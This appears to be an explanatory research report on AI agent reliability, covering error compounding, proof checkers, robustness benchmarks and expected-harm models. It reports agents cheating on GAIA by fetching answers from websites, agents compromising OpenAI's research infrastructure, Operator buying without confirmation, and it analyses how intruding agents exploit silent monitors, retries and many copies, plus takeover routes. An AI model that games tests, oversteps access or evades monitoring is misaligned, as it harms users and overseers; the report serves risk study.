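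Models did badly when they answered without reasoning first. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was almost perfect on the first addition, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes. Its accuracy on each addition also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues set the share of errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The same thing happened with models of more than 200 billion parameters. In contrast, the planted mistakes in maths solutions that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal studied did much less harm to large models.

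Reasoning did solve the problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training these models to succeed at tasks makes them less likely to continue earlier patterns. Another possible explanation is that the models worked out each answer afresh, because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the record. Telling models that didn't reason first to check their own answers helped only partly.

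They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four models date from 2025. If a single slip spoils the total, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one slip in 10,000 additions. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six additions.

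Adding numbers is very different from running a company's servers. A sum has only one right answer, its steps are all alike, and it can be split into parts, while a real agent has to choose among many actions of varying difficulty. But the experiment does show that a model can fail at a long task even when it can do every step. It also shows how much the length of the task a model can complete depends on whether it reasons.

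### Tests, error messages and retries

Most agents don't have to rely on their own accuracy to this extent. When a coding agent runs a faulty program, it usually gets an error message that includes the line where the program stopped. The model can read the message, change the line and run the program again, and keep doing so until the error goes away. It can repeat this dozens of times in the time a person would take to read the code.

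Some mistakes don't cause a crash. A program that calculates tax might run normally but give the wrong amount, so programmers also write tests, which compare the program's output with answers they already know. If a test shows that a change broke something that used to work, the agent can go back to a saved copy and try another approach. The agents in Carlini's compiler project recovered this way after repeatedly breaking working code.

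How much this helps depends on the quality of the tests. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers looked at code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real problems in open-source software. All the changes passed the benchmark's tests, but the software's maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of them. An agent that stops when the tests pass will leave every fault the tests don't cover. In the formula, r is high for errors the tests can detect and close to zero for the rest.

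### What a proof checker can do

Mathematics has checkers with far fewer gaps. A proof written in a language such as Lean is precise enough for a program to check that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. The program rejects any proof that contains an invalid step, however plausible that step looks. A model can therefore propose many bad arguments without any of them ending up in the finished proof.

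Suppose a proof needs 100 intermediate results, and a model proves each one correctly in half of its attempts. If it wrote the whole proof in one go, the chance of getting everything right would be 0.5^100, or less than one in 10^30. With a checker that tests each result separately, the model can retry each one until its proof passes, which would take about 200 attempts on average for all 100 results. The checker stops mistakes from accumulating, even though the model is no more accurate on each attempt.

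Agents have used this process on some very long proofs. The classification of finite simple groups is a human proof of about 15,000 pages that lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of agents directed by the company's staff produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. They also found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under a single researcher.

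Both projects began with theorems that people had already proved, but in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, an open problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof was ready a day later.

Someone still has to choose the right statement for a proof checker to verify. If the formal version of a theorem contains a mistake, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong thing. The arithmetic above also assumes that the model has some chance of proving each result, but as the repeated runs on METR's tasks show, it may fail on some every time. The agent then has to find a different route, which the checker can't identify. Failed attempts at a proof do no damage, so the agent can discard as many as it likes, but failed attempts on a live computer system are seldom so harmless.

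### Work without a reliable checker

Agents do noticeably worse on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks taken from its own work and had people grade the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

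On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. An agent can't fix weaknesses that it rates as strengths, so more time and retries may add very little on tasks like these. Coding agents avoid this problem because they can check their code with tests instead of relying on their own judgement.

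Developers see a similar gap in their own research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the 23% in March, but much lower than a 27-hour horizon would suggest. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

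In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from such data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam found that horizons at 80% success were 33 times longer when estimated from benchmarks than inside OpenAI, and 41 times longer than inside Google. However, Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capabilities, not from METR's measurements of those models, and some of the tasks that employees gave to agents may have been impossible. Neither problem seems likely to explain a 33-fold difference on its own. Epoch AI also cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the recent speed-up in AI progress may not extend to tasks where the answer is hard to verify.

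How reassuring this is depends on how good an agent's work must be to cause harm. Epoch's graders were looking for work a good employer would accept. Someone breaking into a computer doesn't need elegant code or original ideas, so an agent that produces 82% of what an employer wants may still be fully capable of a break-in.

### Which harmful tasks provide feedback?

An agent trying to break into a computer system gets a lot of feedback quickly. A login attempt succeeds or fails within seconds, and a program the agent probes returns data, an error or nothing. If the agent can get its own copy of the software, it can practise in private without setting off alarms. Cheating on a test provides similar feedback when the agent can see its score. For tasks like these, evidence from coding is a reasonable guide to what agents can do, but weak performance on altered riddles is not.

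Staying hidden afterwards is a different problem, because a monitoring system doesn't normally notify an intruder that it has flagged something suspicious. The agent may therefore see no difference between being safe and being about to be shut down. It also can't take back an action that someone has already noticed. In early 2026, METR judged that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment but not make it highly robust, which is what one would expect if agents are better at tasks with quick feedback.

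Other harmful projects involve long delays. A campaign to change public opinion may take months to have an effect, and even then it is hard to know which messages worked. Developing a dangerous material may require laboratory experiments that take days or weeks and depend on equipment and people. An agent trying to sabotage research undetected would have to judge whether an expert would find its changes suspicious, and models that overrate their own work are likely to judge this poorly.

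An agent can also get better feedback without any change in the model. If it gains access to security logs, it can see whether it has triggered an alert, and a human accomplice can report what happened in a laboratory. Defenders can limit this feedback by making error messages less revealing and keeping alarms silent. An estimate of what an agent could do therefore has to account for what it can observe as well as how well it reasons.

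## Do agents also fail when their instructions are reworded?

Yes, but rewording alone usually lowers an agent's success rate only modestly. In the most detailed study so far, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy when their instructions were reworded. Agents do much worse when the information they rely on is false or incomplete, and they often continue without detecting the problem.

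An agent can often catch and repair a misreading, but one that it misses can do more damage than a wrong answer to a riddle. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that most research on wording has used single questions, whereas an agent's misreading can affect everything it does afterwards. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "clear out the old accounts", meaning to archive them, and the agent deletes them. The company could lose its records even if the agent did the rest of the job flawlessly.

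### Measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes the same steps and uses the same resources when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it copes when conditions change, for example when a tool stops responding, a database returns dates in a new format or a user phrases a request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks the rules of its task and how bad the consequences are, not whether it has a harmful aim.

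To measure the consistency of results, they average the score (2p − 1)² over all T tasks, where p_t is the share of successful runs on task t:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²

Suppose an agent tries three tasks five times each, and succeeds five times on one, four times on another and never on the last. The tasks score 1, 0.36 and 1, which average to an outcome consistency of 0.79. Another agent that succeeds three times out of five on every task has the same 60% accuracy but an outcome consistency of only 0.04. An employer could keep the more consistent agent away from the task it always fails, but the other agent does no task dependably.

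Prompt robustness compares accuracy on paraphrased instructions with accuracy on the originals:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on originals, 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Because the measure compares averages, it can miss some effects of rewording. An agent would still score 1 if paraphrasing made it fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail.

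### How the tests worked

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest dated from May 2026. Each had to complete tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service and handles requests from simulated customers, such as booking changes and refunds. Earlier research had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

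Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". In separate tests, the researchers made tool calls fail at a rate of 20%, with faults such as timeouts and server errors, and changed data formats and renamed tool settings.

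Where possible, the experiments used a temperature of zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from the models' choice of words. Agents in ordinary use may therefore be less consistent than these results suggest.

### What Rabanser and colleagues found

Models released over 24 months became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's latest scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

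Agents coped better with technical faults than with paraphrased instructions. Fault robustness ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and eight of the 15 agents had a perfect score. Prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 and was only weakly correlated with accuracy (about 0.1 across all 15 agents). The agent with the highest prompt robustness got only 50.3% of its tasks right.

Paraphrasing did little harm to most of the leading models on τ-bench, but some lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a customer service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so it is likely to do the right thing whatever the wording. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to an entirely different search. This may also explain why paraphrasing did so little harm to Claude Opus 4.5 on the multiple-choice questions that Romanou and colleagues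 used. If this explanation is right, rewording should matter most for open-ended tasks, which include many of the harmful ones.

Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. One that got just 16.7% of its tasks right scored 0.80, mostly because it kept failing the same ones. An early version of the study reported lower scores, using a formula that gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all.

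Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence they are right closer to 80% of the time. Their confidence scores have improved less at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GAIA, some of the latest models were worse at this than older ones. A user who asks such an agent how confident it is will get a fair idea of its average performance, but little indication of whether it will get the current task wrong.

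The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. The least accurate agent had the worst record, breaking at least one rule in about a third of its tasks. Its low accuracy evidently didn't prevent violations, but most were of low or moderate severity, and we can't tell from them whether it could carry out a long harmful plan.

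### How far can these scores be trusted?

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds back the results. A scaffold that asked the user to confirm unclear instructions might make the same model much more robust.

They relied on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to judge whether agents had broken any rules, and it may have missed subtle violations by newer models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found problems with other safety scores too, as three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. A model that did well at avoiding harmful tasks could be among the worst at recognising that another agent's behaviour was harmless.

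The fault tests were milder than they sound. In the published pseudocode, the software around a tool handles a fault by retrying the call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the share of calls that actually fail is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

An agent that made 20 calls would have only about a one in three chance of seeing any error. The high scores for fault robustness are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well when their tools break.

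Although the agents were unreliable, they could still find ways to cheat. While preparing the final version of the study, the researchers discovered many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted GAIA's answers. They then blocked the main sites and closed two other leaks.

### False and missing information

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with unhelpful users, who might contradict themselves or change the subject, and unreliable tools, which might fail or return false data. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, and tool problems did more damage than user problems. Agents could often work out what an unclear user meant, but they had no way to guess what a broken tool would have reported. The researchers tuned these disruptions to do as much harm as possible to one agent while keeping the tasks solvable, so accuracy would probably fall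 less in everyday use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a much smaller study of two models, found that a mixture of synonyms, paraphrases and distracting details lowered performance by 8.8%.

Wang and colleagues also concluded that reasoning models tended to be less robust, because they treated meaningless noise as an important clue and built an argument around it. The scores in the paper don't clearly support this. When tools were unreliable in customer service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.71 to 0.48 without reasoning, but only from 0.73 to 0.57 with it. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable.

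More recent models have the same weaknesses, though the best are less affected. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and 25 tasks that span several software applications, after removing information, adding irrelevant material or introducing errors. The models lost an average of 21.8% of their score on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol lost only 5.7% on the professional tasks and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell from 88.0 to 47.0. The changes to the tasks went well beyond rewording. On the software tasks, the most damaging change was leaving out part of the user's request, so the agent had to ask for it.

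Agents rarely noticed that anything was wrong. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered version of a task despite having completed the original. In 27 of these runs, it never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. Most often, it accepted a false value and used it in the rest of its work. All 30 runs come from one model that did badly in these tests, but *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) found something similar in eight models working on scientific tasks. When the data they relied on had been altered, their accuracy fell by 34 to 53 percentage points, but their progress through the task fell by less than four points.

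In these studies, agents that met an unexpected detail failed the task but usually kept going, whereas on the argument from brittleness the detail should have stopped their plans. An agent that keeps going can cause accidents. For example, a customer service agent with an outdated policy document could keep approving refunds under the old rules.

The same weakness could help a defender against an agent with a harmful aim. In tests on another model, Hunyuan-3-High, giving a tool a false description lowered the success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by five. An agent can easily notice a missing tool, but a false description produces no error message. Planting false information might slow down an intruding agent more than blocking its access would. This result comes from only 19 edits tested on one fairly weak model, so it still needs testing on the models most capable of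 breaking in.

### Does brittleness on puzzles predict failure in agents?

No study seems to have tested the same models on both altered puzzles and altered agent tasks, so nobody has directly measured how well one predicts the other. The closest comparison is *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which turned GSM8K's school maths problems into search tasks. The agent saw only the final question and had to find the facts in a database of about 32,000 documents. GPT-5 solved 67% of the problems, roughly 33 percentage points fewer than when it received all the relevant documents, and some models lost as much as 80 points.

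The maths was no harder than before, so the agents struggled mainly with the search. GPT-5 used its search tools about ten times per problem, while DeepSeek-V3, which solved only 19%, used them less than once on average. We can't tell from an altered riddle whether a model will keep looking for information it needs.

Some models appear in several of these studies, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows four models from 2025. Each loss is a share of the model's normal score on customer service tasks, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results with reasoning turned on.

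| Model | Altered puzzles solved, *PHANTOM RECALL* | Loss with unhelpful users | Loss with unreliable tools | Search problems solved, *GSM-Agent* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | 3% | 19% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 8% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | 16% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | under 50% | 14% | 47% | 25% |

o3 did best on every measure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on all but one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched o3 on the altered puzzles, then lost twice as much accuracy to unreliable tools and solved far fewer search problems. With only four models, tested by different teams under different conditions, this proves very little. It is what one would expect if general ability helps with everything but puzzle scores say little about how two strong models will compare as agents.

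Studies disagree on whether models' performance on unaltered questions predicts their performance as agents. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used models' answers to a small, selected set of ordinary test questions to predict their scores on four agent benchmarks. Across 14 models, the predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average. *APTBench* (2025) found that scores on GSM8K and similar tests correlated weakly, and mostly negatively, with agent performance. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found only weak correlations between agent performance and scores on tests of how well models handle long documents.

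These findings are compatible, because the questions in *PACE* were chosen to predict agent scores, while most capable models now do well on GSM8K. Some short questions predict how a model will perform as an agent, but no one has shown that altered puzzles do.

Even robustness on one set of agent tasks may not predict robustness on another. Xu and colleagues found that the models' rankings on their two benchmarks were almost unrelated. Kimi-K3, for example, lost the least on the professional tasks but ranked in the middle on the software tasks. Some of this mismatch may be chance, since each model attempted each version of a task only once. But if results don't carry over between two kinds of office work, a puzzle score is a poor basis for predicting how an agent would behave inside a company's servers.

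### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Reliability needs separate study while agents are imperfect, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as in the example of the two agents that were both right 60% of the time. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, and rewording would never make it fail, so someone could argue that reliability will simply arrive as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect.

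In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability may not be improving slowly in absolute terms, even though it is improving slowly relative to accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think unpredictable failures would matter in high-stakes autonomous work until accuracy reached at least 99.9%.

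*AgentPerturb* gives the objection some support. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. But with ten models the relationship was not statistically significant, and there were large exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on a general capability index, yet they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on the professional tasks.

Who is right matters less for estimates of harm, because an agent can become much more effective without becoming more reliable by these measures. If an agent's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% while its prompt robustness stays at 0.9, its success rate on reworded tasks rises from 45% to 72%. It then completes far more reworded tasks, including any harmful ones within its abilities.

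## When does a high failure rate prevent harm?

A high failure rate prevents harm mainly when the harm takes many correct steps and failed attempts alert someone who can stop the agent. It offers little protection when a single bad command can cause the harm, or when the agent can keep trying without anyone noticing. Unreliability may also discourage companies from trusting agents with anything dangerous, but agents that fail more than half of their longer tasks already work inside sensitive systems.

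### The parts of expected harm

Engineers often measure risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues, who credit this idea to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, apply it to agents that break the rules of their task. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, counting a minor violation as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. A serious violation therefore counts as only four times as bad as a minor one, which may be reasonable for airline refunds but would badly understate the difference between misplacing a file and wiping a hospital's records.

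An agent that sets out to do harm may get several tries, so the estimate needs two more quantities. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, d the chance that someone notices a failed attempt and stops the agent, N the largest number of attempts the agent could make, and S the severity of the harm if it succeeds. An attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails and gets the agent stopped with probability (1 − p)d. It fails unnoticed with probability q = (1 − p)(1 − d), and then the agent can try again. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first try, the second and so on gives

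expected harm = S × p × (1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

The formula counts only the harm the agent was attempting. Accidents, and any damage that failed attempts do along the way, need separate estimates.

Unreliability lowers p, especially for long tasks. It could raise or lower d. A clumsy attack leaves failed logins and crashed programs behind, which makes it easier to catch. But if agents make a lot of innocent mistakes, a real attack is harder to pick out. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, and in 200 of them the agent does something odd by mistake. If there is also one real attack that looks similar, and the security team has time to investigate only 50 cases a day, it has about a one in four chance of investigating the attack.

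The effect on N is mixed too. A company may give an error-prone agent less to do, but it may also get used to seeing the agent make repeated attempts. As for S, Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both get 80% of their tasks right. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Their shared failure rate cannot be used to tell which agent is more dangerous.

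### Twenty right steps or one wrong command

Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 correct steps, and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time but cannot repair its mistakes. It completes the plan about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Suppose the same agent also does ordinary 20-step jobs, and one in 100 of its mistakes is destructive, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Each step then has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident, so about 2% of jobs cause one.

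| Accuracy on each step | Harmful 20-step plan succeeds | Ordinary 20-step job ends in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 36% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02% |

As accuracy improves, the plan becomes more likely to work and the accident less likely. An unreliable agent is therefore safer only if the main worry is elaborate plans rather than accidents. Agents do ordinary jobs far more often than they attempt elaborate harmful plans. If its agents were 90% accurate, a company that gave them 1,000 such jobs a day would have about 20 accidents a day.

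The one-in-100 figure is only an illustration, but Rabanser and colleagues have measured rule-breaking in tests. GPT-5.5 committed violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%, as Nathan Witkin notes in *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay on the Substack site arachnemag. If every task carries the same 6% risk, an agent is more likely than not to commit at least one such violation within 12 tasks. Some violations do no immediate damage, such as when an agent skips an identity check but the caller is the real account holder.

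Witkin also takes the argument about long plans further than most, arguing that if agents can't do most office work, they won't "string together thousands, or even millions of high-precision, high-stakes executions" to take over the world. The arithmetic supports this for steps that an agent can't redo. An even chance of completing 1,000 such steps requires 99.93% accuracy on each, and a million steps require 99.99993%. GPT-5's rate of about one slip in 10,000 additions would be low enough for 1,000 steps but far too high for a million, and running a secret campaign is much harder than adding.

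But an agent can repair many of its mistakes, as it does when it writes software, so the calculation applies only to the steps where one mistake ends the attempt. Nobody knows how many such steps a takeover would involve. A break-in or a theft would involve far fewer, so even a very good argument that agents can't take over the world wouldn't rule out most of the harms in this report.

### Trying again

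If an agent has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, 50 independent attempts succeed at least once 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). This assumes that nobody stops it after a failure. If someone might, and the agent otherwise keeps trying for as long as it takes, the formula for expected harm simplifies to

chance of success before capture = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table shows the result for an agent that succeeds on 2% of its attempts and for one that succeeds on 20%.

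| Chance that a failed attempt gets the agent stopped (d) | Agent with p = 2% | Agent with p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 20% |
| 50% | 4% | 33% |
| 10% | 17% | 71% |
| 1% | 67% | 96% |

When half of all failures get the agent stopped, the less reliable agent is about one-eighth as likely to succeed as the more reliable one. When only one failure in 100 gets it stopped, the less reliable agent still succeeds two-thirds of the time, and an agent ten times more reliable is less than 1.5 times as likely to succeed. So unreliability protects people best where monitoring is already good. But monitoring failures can't stop an agent that succeeds on its first attempt, as the first row shows.

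An agent with a deadline has fewer chances. With d at 1% and no more than 50 attempts, the 67% falls to 52%.

The value of d depends heavily on the task. A bank's website will usually lock someone out after a few wrong passwords, so d is high. When an agent practises on its own copy of the bank's software, d is close to zero, and the 98% of attempts that fail use only time and computing power.

Running many copies of an agent has a similar effect if catching one doesn't stop the others. When d is 50%, a single agent with a 2% success rate has a 4% chance of succeeding before it is caught, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent copies succeeds is 55%. Defenders can prevent this by stopping every copy at the first alarm. OpenAI did something like this on 20 July 2026, according to its September post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). After discovering that agents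 had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the whole container service in which its models ran during training.

Stopping one model may leave many others running. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments because they might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used to train Astra fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers used more for other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. The restriction therefore hardly reduced the total amount of training, though it probably still reduced the risk if the other models were less able to do harm.

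### When the same attempt always fails

The 64% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but many of a model's failures are not. Suppose an agent's success depends entirely on the wording of its instructions, so that 2% of wordings always work and the rest never do. Its average success rate is still 2%. If it picks one wording at random and repeats it 50 times, its chance of at least one success is 2%, because a wording that fails once will fail every time. If it tries 50 different wordings picked at random, its chance is 64% again.

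Most real cases probably fall in between. If an agent can't succeed against half of its targets and succeeds on 4% of attempts against the rest, the average is again 2%, and 50 attempts on one target have about a 44% chance of producing at least one success. Retries help less when success rates vary like this, as GPT-5's did across METR's tasks. They help more if the agent learns from its failures. An agent that starts at 2% and gains one percentage point after every ten attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding within 50.

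Failures appear to be spread across tasks very differently in two of the benchmarks that Witkin lists. On a version of τ-bench about customer support at a financial company, GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of tasks on a single try and about 21% on all four of four tries. If it had the same chance on every task, and each try were independent, the second figure would be about 2% (0.37^4). So it did some tasks dependably, and retrying the others would help less than the average suggests. On TaxBench, a benchmark made from real tax work, the corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 Pro were 78% on one try and 29% on all five of five tries, which is almost exactly what those assumptions predict (0.78^5 ≈ 0.29). Its failures may have been random, or Rivet, the company behind TaxBench, may have calculated the second figure from the first.

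Repetition helps very little when the agent lacks information. Human-in-Loop-Bench removes or obscures something an agent needs and tests whether it asks a simulated user for help. Models completed 75% to 89% of tasks at least once in three tries when they had complete information, but only 4% to 24% when something was missing. The best score with missing information since then is about 29%. A harmful plan that depends on a password the agent doesn't have might fail in the same way, however many times the agent repeats it. The agent would have a better chance if it asked for the password or looked for it.

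An agent that gets stuck can reword its plan or switch to another tool, and a person who wants it to do harm can keep rephrasing the request. Requests also vary without anyone intending it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that 26% of the deployed systems it surveyed had between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day. If one request in a million triggers a dangerous action, a system with 100,000 requests a day will receive one about every ten days. Testers who repeated a few hundred standard requests would almost certainly never see such a request.

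Detection can also be uneven, which makes matters worse. Suppose that a monitoring system catches half of all failed attempts because it catches every failed attack of one kind and none of another. An agent that uses the first kind has a 2% chance of succeeding before it is caught, while one that uses the second can keep trying until it succeeds. If the two kinds are equally common, the average chance of success is 51%, compared with 4% if the system had a 50% chance of catching each failure. A company that knows only its average detection rate could therefore be far less safe than it thinks.

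### Do companies keep unreliable agents out of dangerous positions?

These calculations assume that the agent already has access. Someone could reply that nobody will put an agent in charge of a power station while it fails one job in ten, so unreliability limits S by limiting what the agent can reach. In some ways this is a better argument than the one from long plans, because it also covers accidents.

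Rabanser and colleagues set the threshold for such work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. At 10,000 tasks a day, 99.9% accuracy still means ten failures a day, while 99.999% means one every ten days. The target in aviation is stricter, at no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Companies do hold back because AI products are unreliable. In Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026), Droege, whose company supplies AI data, said customers were put off by products that worked beautifully most of the time and then made a huge mistake. He has an interest in saying so, since Scale hopes to sell the remedy, but Pan and colleagues found much the same. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system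 in trial or regular use. In 68% of those systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams often started with their own employees as users, because mistakes there did less harm and someone could catch them. Even when agents dealt with outside customers, a human expert usually had the final check.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, uses this evidence to make a case against sudden AI takeover. Skorburg considers four routes, in which AI systems make themselves indispensable to officials, run a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught, behave well until robots can replace human supply chains, or compromise every computer on Earth at once. All four require AI that is reliable over a long period and despite opposition. But progress has been much slower in politics and organisations than in maths and coding, where a computer can check the answers.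 Most agents in use today are also on what Skorburg calls "short leashes".

An agent limited to ten steps can't run a criminal enterprise, but it can easily delete a database or send out customers' records. Pan and colleagues' survey is about a year old, and the teams that named their models were mostly using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or o3, all of which newer models have overtaken. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their interviews are better evidence that teams limit agents on purpose and would probably loosen the limits if agents became more dependable.

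Skorburg expects some agents to be used in dangerous settings despite being unreliable. He considers a recoverable catastrophe likely, for example from AI-assisted cyberattacks or from unreliable agents connected to weapons and infrastructure. He uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a takeover, and accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society. He thinks the reliability gap protects against decisive risks but adds to accumulative ones.

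Skorburg's own comparison with self-driving cars also counts against the idea that unreliable machines don't get released. Waymo spent more than a decade developing its cars before it opened a driverless taxi service to the public, starting in a suburb with new roads and reliably sunny weather. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same roads. By contrast, developers of language-model agents released them to the public while their reliability was still far behind their capabilities.

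The 99.9% threshold is likewise a recommendation. Rabanser and colleagues want companies to require minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real work. But their paper opens with agents that companies and governments released anyway, including OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

### The access that agents already have

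AI companies' use of their own agents is a good test of the argument, because those companies know their agents' weaknesses better than anyone. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, far below 99.9%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were nevertheless spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

According to OpenAI's September figures, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work by mid-August, up from less than one before June. Agents wrote research and infrastructure code, monitored training runs and fixed technical problems that researchers used to take to colleagues. People still set the research priorities, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. But a person who steps in once or twice during such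 a task isn't approving every command, and agents compromised the research infrastructure in July despite this oversight.

Why would a company give so much access to agents that fail so often? Let B be the value of a successful task, C the cost of running the agent and checking its work, and L the average loss to the company from a failed task. Using the agent pays when

pB > C + (1 − p)L

Suppose a success saves $300 of a researcher's time and each task costs $60 to run and check. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, it is worth using unless the average failure costs more than about $144 on top of the $60. Most failures cost much less, because someone throws the work away. The agent needs 99.9% reliability only when failures are extremely expensive or nobody checks the results.

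L also covers only the losses that the company expects to pay, so it may leave out damage to other people and rare disasters that have never happened. Some faults are also hard to see. On SusVibes, a benchmark of real programming tasks listed by Witkin, the coding tool Cursor with Claude Fable 5 wrote code that worked 72.6% of the time but was secure only 29% of the time. A customer who tests only whether the program runs will be fairly happy with that. Unreliability can keep an agent away from important systems only if the people in charge notice the failures that matter.

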